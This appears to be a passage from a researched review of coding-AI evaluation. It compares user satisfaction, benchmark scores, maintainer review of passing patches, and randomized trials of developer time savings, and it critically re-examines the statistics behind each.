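The same-population condition holds only roughly here, because people who gave ratings sent noticeably more messages than people who didn't, although the other features were similar. If dissatisfied people tend to close the window without rating the agent, the predictions can correct for this only as far as it shows up in the 15 features.

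### Which results depend on the predictions

In the paper's text, satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. In its full results, which the table shows with 95% confidence intervals, the differences are 5.0% and 6.9%. If these are all percentages of the average rating of 4.07 stars, the differences are between a fifth and a third of a star.

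| Change to the agent | Real ratings only | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |

The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is significant even without the predictions, using only the real ratings. The other two results are significant only when the predictions are added. Adding them narrowed the intervals by about 40% on average across four experiments.

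That is a surprisingly large improvement. In cross-validation, the predictor's ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings on sessions it hadn't been trained on. At that correlation, with 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, the formula should narrow an interval by about 4%. The predictor may have worked much better on the sessions in these experiments. But if it had been trained on the sessions it was scoring, its predictions would look more accurate than they are and the intervals would be too narrow. The GPT-5 result is safer because it doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

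### Seven benchmarks and seven kinds of task

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues also sorted the rated sessions into seven kinds of task and matched each kind with a benchmark. A positive number in the table means the second model of the pair did better.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4: users | Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: users | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2 | +22.8 | +4.0 | +21.8 |
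| Fixing automated builds | +20.0 | −4.4 | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing codebase issues | +15.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Fixing underspecified issues | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research on the web | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 led on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of task. Benchmark scores and user preferences differed most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but 17.9% behind with users.

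The paper reports a correlation of 0.66 between the two columns for the first pair of models. For the second pair it reports a weak negative correlation, −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text. But recalculating the correlations from the differences in the same table gives about 0.63 for the first pair and +0.30 for the second. The published numbers therefore don't support the claim that GPT-5's benchmark gains and user ratings moved in opposite directions.

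Seven data points would be too few to support that claim anyway. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from about −0.19 to 0.94, and the interval around −0.18 runs from −0.82 to 0.66. Removing a single task, automated builds, also changes the second correlation from +0.30 to −0.35.

The points are also uncertain, since some are based on as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the size of the prediction errors, individual ratings seem to vary by about 1.2 stars. If each model had 35 ratings for a task, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 14%. By that standard, only two of the seven differences in user ratings between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are clear. Users preferred GPT-5 for fixing automated builds and Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code from scratch.

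This correlation also doesn't test the ranking claim directly, because it measures whether a model improved most with users on the tasks where it improved most on benchmarks. Users could dislike a new model on every task and the correlation could still be 1, provided they disliked it least where its benchmark gains were largest. Comparing overall satisfaction gives better evidence. GPT-5 led on benchmarks but had lower overall satisfaction than the other model. This is one reversal between two models from 2025, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

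### Whether satisfaction is the right measure

GPT-5's mistakes don't easily explain its low ratings. In the rated sessions, an automated analysis of users' messages found signs of misunderstanding in 18% of GPT-5 sessions and 28% of Claude Sonnet 4 sessions, and signs of unfinished work in 35% and 46%, respectively. GPT-5 had the lower rate for all seven kinds of failure examined, although most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

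GPT-5's users also sent fewer messages, about 13.5 per session compared with 19.2, so there were fewer messages that could contain a complaint. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues think these users gave up earlier. Fewer GPT-5 sessions included a code push (45%, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4), which supports this. But developers who get a good answer quickly also send fewer messages.

Across all rated sessions, satisfaction correlated at only 0.12 with pushing code. We shouldn't expect a correlation near 1, because some pushed code is bad and some good sessions end with an explanation and no new code. Still, a rating isn't a substitute for checking the work. In RealHumanEval, people gave lower ratings to a model that made them faster.

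Ratings can, however, reflect things that tests miss. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that correctness and instruction following together predicted people's preferences much better than either did alone. This could matter in practice because violated constraints were the most common complaint in the session records. Satisfaction is therefore reasonable evidence about which model people would rather work with, but much weaker evidence about which model's code is correct, and no evidence about how much time either model saves.

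### Benchmark scores and live tests of GitHub Copilot

Companies can compare benchmark scores with what people do instead of what they say. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 completed live tests at Microsoft. In each test, randomly chosen users received a candidate version of Copilot's suggestion software while a control group kept the current one.

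One offline benchmark was a version of HumanEval in which the model fills in missing code. Scores on its multi-line problems had rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.36 with the amount of accepted code that users kept. Higher scores on another benchmark, built from recorded editing sessions, correlated with more accepted suggestions, but more strongly with more dismissed ones (0.84 and 0.60 in the project's two phases). A model that makes more suggestions will often have more of them accepted and more of them dismissed.

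In the most promising test, a model judged new suggestions using developers' responses to earlier ones. Versions with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to receive fewer dismissals, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45. However, none of the correlations the team showed was significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

These results show why Microsoft doesn't release a new version based on its offline scores alone. But each correlation came from only 8 to 10 live tests of closely related versions, so the results don't show that HumanEval would fail to separate a good model from a bad one.

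### What real requests repair

Some teams have tried to make benchmark tasks more realistic. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Harvest from requests that Meta's developers had typed into a coding assistant. One developer complained that a search filter wasn't working and pointed to another file as an example of how it should behave. Others named internal tools without explaining them.

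For each task, the researchers found a developer's request that had led to a change in Meta's codebase, then removed that change from the current code. The agent gets the request verbatim and must write a new change that passes tests that fail without it. The team plans to renew the tasks regularly, because old versions of the company's tools expire and old changes become hard to remove cleanly.

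This fixes several weaknesses of SWE-bench. The code is private, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The most common language is Hack, which Meta developed, and refactoring and new features are more common than bug fixes. Developers also addressed their requests to an assistant, whereas SWE-bench uses bug reports written for other people.

Harvest tasks still start with one message and end with fixed tests. Jha and colleagues used only conversations in which the developer had sent a single request, so the five-message session about the customer list would not qualify. They also excluded changes that had taken more than one conversation, requests that tests couldn't check, and sessions that didn't lead to a merged change. These filters reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks, and the team acknowledges that these are probably clearer than typical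 requests.

The five models solved only 42.9% to 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, within about a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. The best score is surprisingly low, given that every request had led to merged code. Developers may have finished some of the original changes by hand, and the tests may reject some acceptable alternative solutions.

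The difference between 58.2% on Harvest and a score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure how much performance drops in real use, because the scores belong to different models with different tools. Jha and colleagues didn't measure the gap for the same model under the same conditions. Even if they had, the tasks also differ in language, codebase and wording, so the gap wouldn't show which of these made Harvest harder.

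*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) uses real behavior more indirectly, basing its kinds of problem on developers' activity but including none of their own code. From records of over a billion code completions at Microsoft, the researchers sampled 50,000, favoring suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily edited. They labeled 3,000 by hand and used these to derive six categories, such as using a specialized library or continuing a pattern. Three language models then wrote the 1,800 benchmark problems, and people reviewed them.

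The benchmark also has equal numbers of problems in each category and in each of six programming languages, although Python and JavaScript make up about 55% of the real completions. Equal numbers make it easier to see where a model is weak, but they also mean that the overall score doesn't estimate how often a typical suggestion would work.

GPT-5.5 came first with 43.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 40.5%. Opus passed only 9.9% of the C# problems, so it must have averaged about 47% in the other five languages. Kumarappan and colleagues interpret the low C# score as a real weakness. But Mistral Medium 3.5's C# answers had no measurable similarity to the reference solutions, which looks more like a formatting failure. If formatting also lowered Opus's score, the order of the top three could be wrong.

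A second ranking, based on how relevant and helpful the code looked to a model acting as judge, was very different.

| Model | Problems passed | Judge's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

The judge's scores agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 450 completions (rank correlation 0.81). People reading the code might therefore also favor Llama and Mistral, whose answers fail the tests more often. This is a particular problem for votes cast within seven seconds.

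### Vague requests and a second round

CursorBench keeps more of the vagueness that Harvest filters out. Its tasks come from sessions in which engineers at Cursor used the code editor their company makes. One consists of an error log and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Another tests whether the model will challenge a user who blames the wrong part of the program. An AI grader marks the results, since a vague request can have many good answers.

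In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow the company's measurements of live use more closely than public benchmarks do. A developer would want this comparison, but it comes from the company that built the benchmark, and Jain does not report a correlation.

*Trace2Eval* (2026), another benchmark based on records of real work, scores 129 tasks twice, before and after the model revises its work using a grading rubric. This tests whether a model can use criticism, but the criticism comes from a prepared list, not from a user whose requirements change.

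### The software around the model

These production studies also show how much the scaffold can change a result. In one of Microsoft's live tests, both groups had the same Copilot model, but for one group the editor did not repeat suggestions the developer had ignored. Dismissals fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in the number of suggestions users accepted.

The scaffold affected whether a new model looked like an improvement. When Microsoft changed only the model, the new one raised dismissals by 12.2% compared with the models it was meant to replace. In a separate test that also included four changes to the editor software, dismissals fell by 10.1%. Neither result would be significant after correction for the 12 measures in each test, but the 22.4% reduction would be.

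Chat models asked to fill a gap in existing code often repeated the code around it, which made some of them unusable in Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues told the models to repeat a little of that code deliberately, then had a program remove the overlap. Without that program, users would have been voting largely on formatting. On a fill-in version of HumanEval, the method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

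Chen, Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the scaffold, because showing the agent's plan raised satisfaction by only 3.1%. In the real ratings alone, however, showing the plan had a larger estimated effect (5.3%) than upgrading from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 (3.9%), though both estimates were uncertain. Showing a plan is also a small change to the scaffold compared with giving the agent better tools.

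Jha and colleagues tested a larger change on Harvest and found that an agent with about three times as many tools, including better code search, consistently beat a basic one using the same model. They also gave both agents files in which developers had described their project's conventions and build steps. The files raised the basic agent's score by 6.4 points, much more than the difference between the top three models, but made its runs about 32% slower. The files didn't help the better-equipped agent and may have hurt it slightly.

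The amount of reasoning a user pays for can matter as much as the choice of model. On Cursor's CursorBench 4.1 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Neon scores 57.7% at medium effort and 65.4% at extra high effort, while the average cost per task rises from $3.07 to $10.67. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% at its maximum setting, so which model scores higher depends on the settings the developer chooses.

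## Expert review of passing code and field trials of time saved

A developer can accept a suggestion within seven seconds, or give an agent five stars, and only later find that the code needs rewriting or that she would have finished sooner without AI. Researchers can check whether the code is good enough by asking a project's maintainers if they would accept it, and whether AI saves time by timing developers with and without it.

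### What maintainers think of code that passes the tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into an open-source project. These four work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real repairs to Python projects. The patches were attempts at tasks from the benchmark by four Anthropic models and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 patches by people and didn't reveal the source of any patch.

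The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes. In the main comparison, METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as rejected, so an agent's unadjusted merge rate could not exceed its benchmark score.

The patches by people were the original repairs, which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Review is partly a matter of judgment, and METR allowed for this by dividing each agent's merge rate by the human one:

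adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

An agent with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%, because its acceptance rate is half that of the human repairs.

The merge rate averaged 34.9 points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below afterwards. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but produced an acceptable patch for only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

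The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The average gap would still be large across that range, at between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some repairs that were already part of their project, which would make the 68% too high and the gap too wide. On the other hand, METR made approval easier for the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to demand new tests.

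Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect one strict reviewer.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person.

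| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by both standards, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. OpenHands users had also preferred an Anthropic model to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 did better on benchmarks. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate, so differences of a few minutes in the last column may mean little. METR doesn't argue against comparing models by their benchmark scores.

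The evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and merge rates grew over time is weaker still. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than scores. The study gives good evidence that the scores overstated how much of the agents' code was ready to merge in 2024 and 2025, but not that the overstatement was growing.

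METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. The study replaces the tests with a stricter judge, but it still measures only p from the earlier repair formula, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. An agent could probably act on a comment about naming rules in its next attempt, but the study doesn't measure how often this would happen.

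### When the tests reject good code

METR could also have missed good patches, since it assumed that maintainers would reject any that failed the tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task with a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%.

Wrong rejections are a bigger problem in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended after deciding that SWE-bench Verified was no longer reliable. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers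 reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

OpenAI describes four main faults:

- The tests demand a particular implementation that the task description doesn't mention.
- The description leaves out a requirement that the tests check and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- The description is misleading or contradicts the tests.
- The tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

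Any of the first three faults can make an agent fail despite good work, while the last, weak test coverage, can give it credit for bad work. The engineers chose weak test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks and another fault in about 25%, so more of the known faults make scores too low than too high. But the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have been worse at finding tests that let bad solutions pass.

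Models can sometimes pass a broken task. If every fault in that 25% had prevented a pass, no model could have scored above about 75%, yet the best score was already 80.3%. Some models must have guessed the missing detail or known it from elsewhere, perhaps from seeing the original code in training. A higher score may partly reflect better guesses about what the tests require, which isn't much use to a developer who wants something different.

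OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' source, which is issues and patches that people wrote while working together, often through long discussions. Suppose a user reports that exporting an empty customer list crashes the program. A maintainer replies that the export should produce a file with only the column headings, and the developer writes that code and a test for the headings. The benchmark then gives an agent only the user's report and grades it with the developer's test. An agent that stops the crash by showing a clear error message has solved the reported problem, but it fails the test because it never saw the maintainer's reply.

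The requirements changed during the original work, much as they did in the session about the customer list. The benchmark item leaves out the conversation, but its test still depends on what people agreed in it. A developer using the same agent could tell it that she wanted the headings. For such a task, the benchmark would underestimate how useful the agent is to her, whereas for the patches that METR's maintainers rejected, it overestimated how much of the code was ready to use.

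### A trial in which AI cost developers time

Code that a maintainer would merge still saves no time if the developer could have written it faster without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and these were randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

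The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. The times included any changes developers made after another person reviewed their code. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't make them look more productive by splitting one job into several.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38%.

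The raw averages showed an even larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. Those forecasts predicted the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, although the developers misjudged how much AI would help.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Scores on one-prompt benchmarks don't account for the time this work takes.

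The researchers think the developers' expertise also contributed, since the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge of the projects. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have saved time with the same models. Leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own in early 2025, so models with substantial benchmark scores could still slow these developers down.

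### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers had begun to use more capable coding agents. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

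Both intervals include zero, so by themselves they don't establish that AI saved time, but they don't rule out large savings for the returning developers. Only ten of the original developers came back, so the change from 19% more time to 18% less compares the full group with part of it.

A bigger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 alone.

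A trial can miss a large time saving if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If she submits only the first nine, the trial will show no saving, even with perfect random assignment.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the savings and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in early 2025, but it considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much more. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some people from taking part. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

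### Company trials and what they count

A trial at Google gave everyone the same task and got a more favorable result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 engineers to add a logging service to existing code with or without three AI features. The features completed code, adjusted pasted code and made changes described in words. Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and the others 114. After controlling for seniority and coding habits, the researchers estimated a 21% time saving, though the interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more.

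| Trial | Task | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | One set task in unfamiliar code | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| METR, early 2025 | Own tasks in familiar projects | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Own tasks | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | Own tasks | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The Google engineers didn't know the code they had to edit, one of the conditions in which Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help more. Giving people a set task also prevents them from holding back the work where AI helps most, but it gives whoever chooses the task a large influence on the result.

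Much larger trials have counted finished work instead of timing it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies gave some developers earlier access than others to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

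The 26% is an estimate for people who used Copilot, and many who could have used it didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. The method divides the difference in output between the invited and uninvited groups by the difference in their use of the tool. If invited developers completed 10% more pull requests and their rate of use was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of using Copilot would be 10% / 0.4, or 25%. This assumes that the invitation affected output only by getting people to use the tool. Newer and more junior developers gained more, which may be another reason METR's highly experienced developers did worse.

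Becker and colleagues object to counting pull requests, because developers with AI might split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply that a company's own conventions keep pull request sizes fairly stable. Their reply seems reasonable for a tool that completes a few lines, but agents can create whole pull requests, which could weaken those conventions.

Results are also hard to combine because studies measure productivity differently. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and counted 187 measures related to productivity, though individual studies typically used only five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

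### More code, but not as much more software

Agents appear to increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using code completion together with supervised and independent agents increased commits by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the versions prepared for users, rose by only 30%.

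*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in 718 companies. After a company adopted coding agents, its developers produced 23% more pull requests but did not resolve significantly more issues. The estimates rule out an increase in resolved issues of more than about 12%. Reviews took longer, included more comments and led to revisions more often. This fits METR's finding that code can pass tests and still need work before a maintainer will accept it.

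Neither study assigned the tools at random, so developers or companies that adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Both research teams looked for such differences or tried to limit them. Demirer and colleagues, for example, found no sign that adopters were becoming more active before they adopted AI.

Developers report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least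 two questions. It could check public work from two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Even when people report their time accurately, their gain in speed can differ from their gain in value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes gains on the tasks people did before they had AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Suppose a developer used to spend eight hours a day fixing bugs. AI doesn't speed that up, but it lets her build a chart of her data in one hour instead of ten. If she now spends seven hours on bugs and one on the chart, her day's work would have taken 17 hours without AI, so she seems to work about twice as fast. But if the chart is worth only slightly more to her than an hour of fixing bugs, the value of her day has barely changed.

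### Trials that compare models

A trial that compares AI with no AI tests whether AI helps, but it can't by itself show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. The developers in METR's trial could choose any tool, and the trial estimated one average effect across their choices. Even if AI had saved them 30% of their time, that result wouldn't show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better or worse than any other model.

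Researchers can't reliably rank models by comparing time saved in separate trials, because the people, tasks and projects also differ. Google's engineers saved time with tools from 2024, while METR's developers lost time with models from 2025, but this doesn't mean Google's older tools were better. To test a ranking, researchers need to randomly assign different models to similar people doing similar work.

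Such trials would need to be large, because two good models will usually differ less from each other than either does from no AI. METR's first trial had a margin of error of about 18.5 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 14 times as many tasks, or around 3,400. A single comparison between two models is also weak evidence about a benchmark, because a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

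METR has begun to test this kind of design in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The study randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task and two models, and because everyone used AI, it doesn't show how much either model helped compared with working without AI. RealHumanEval included several models and a group without AI, but its tasks took only about six minutes each.
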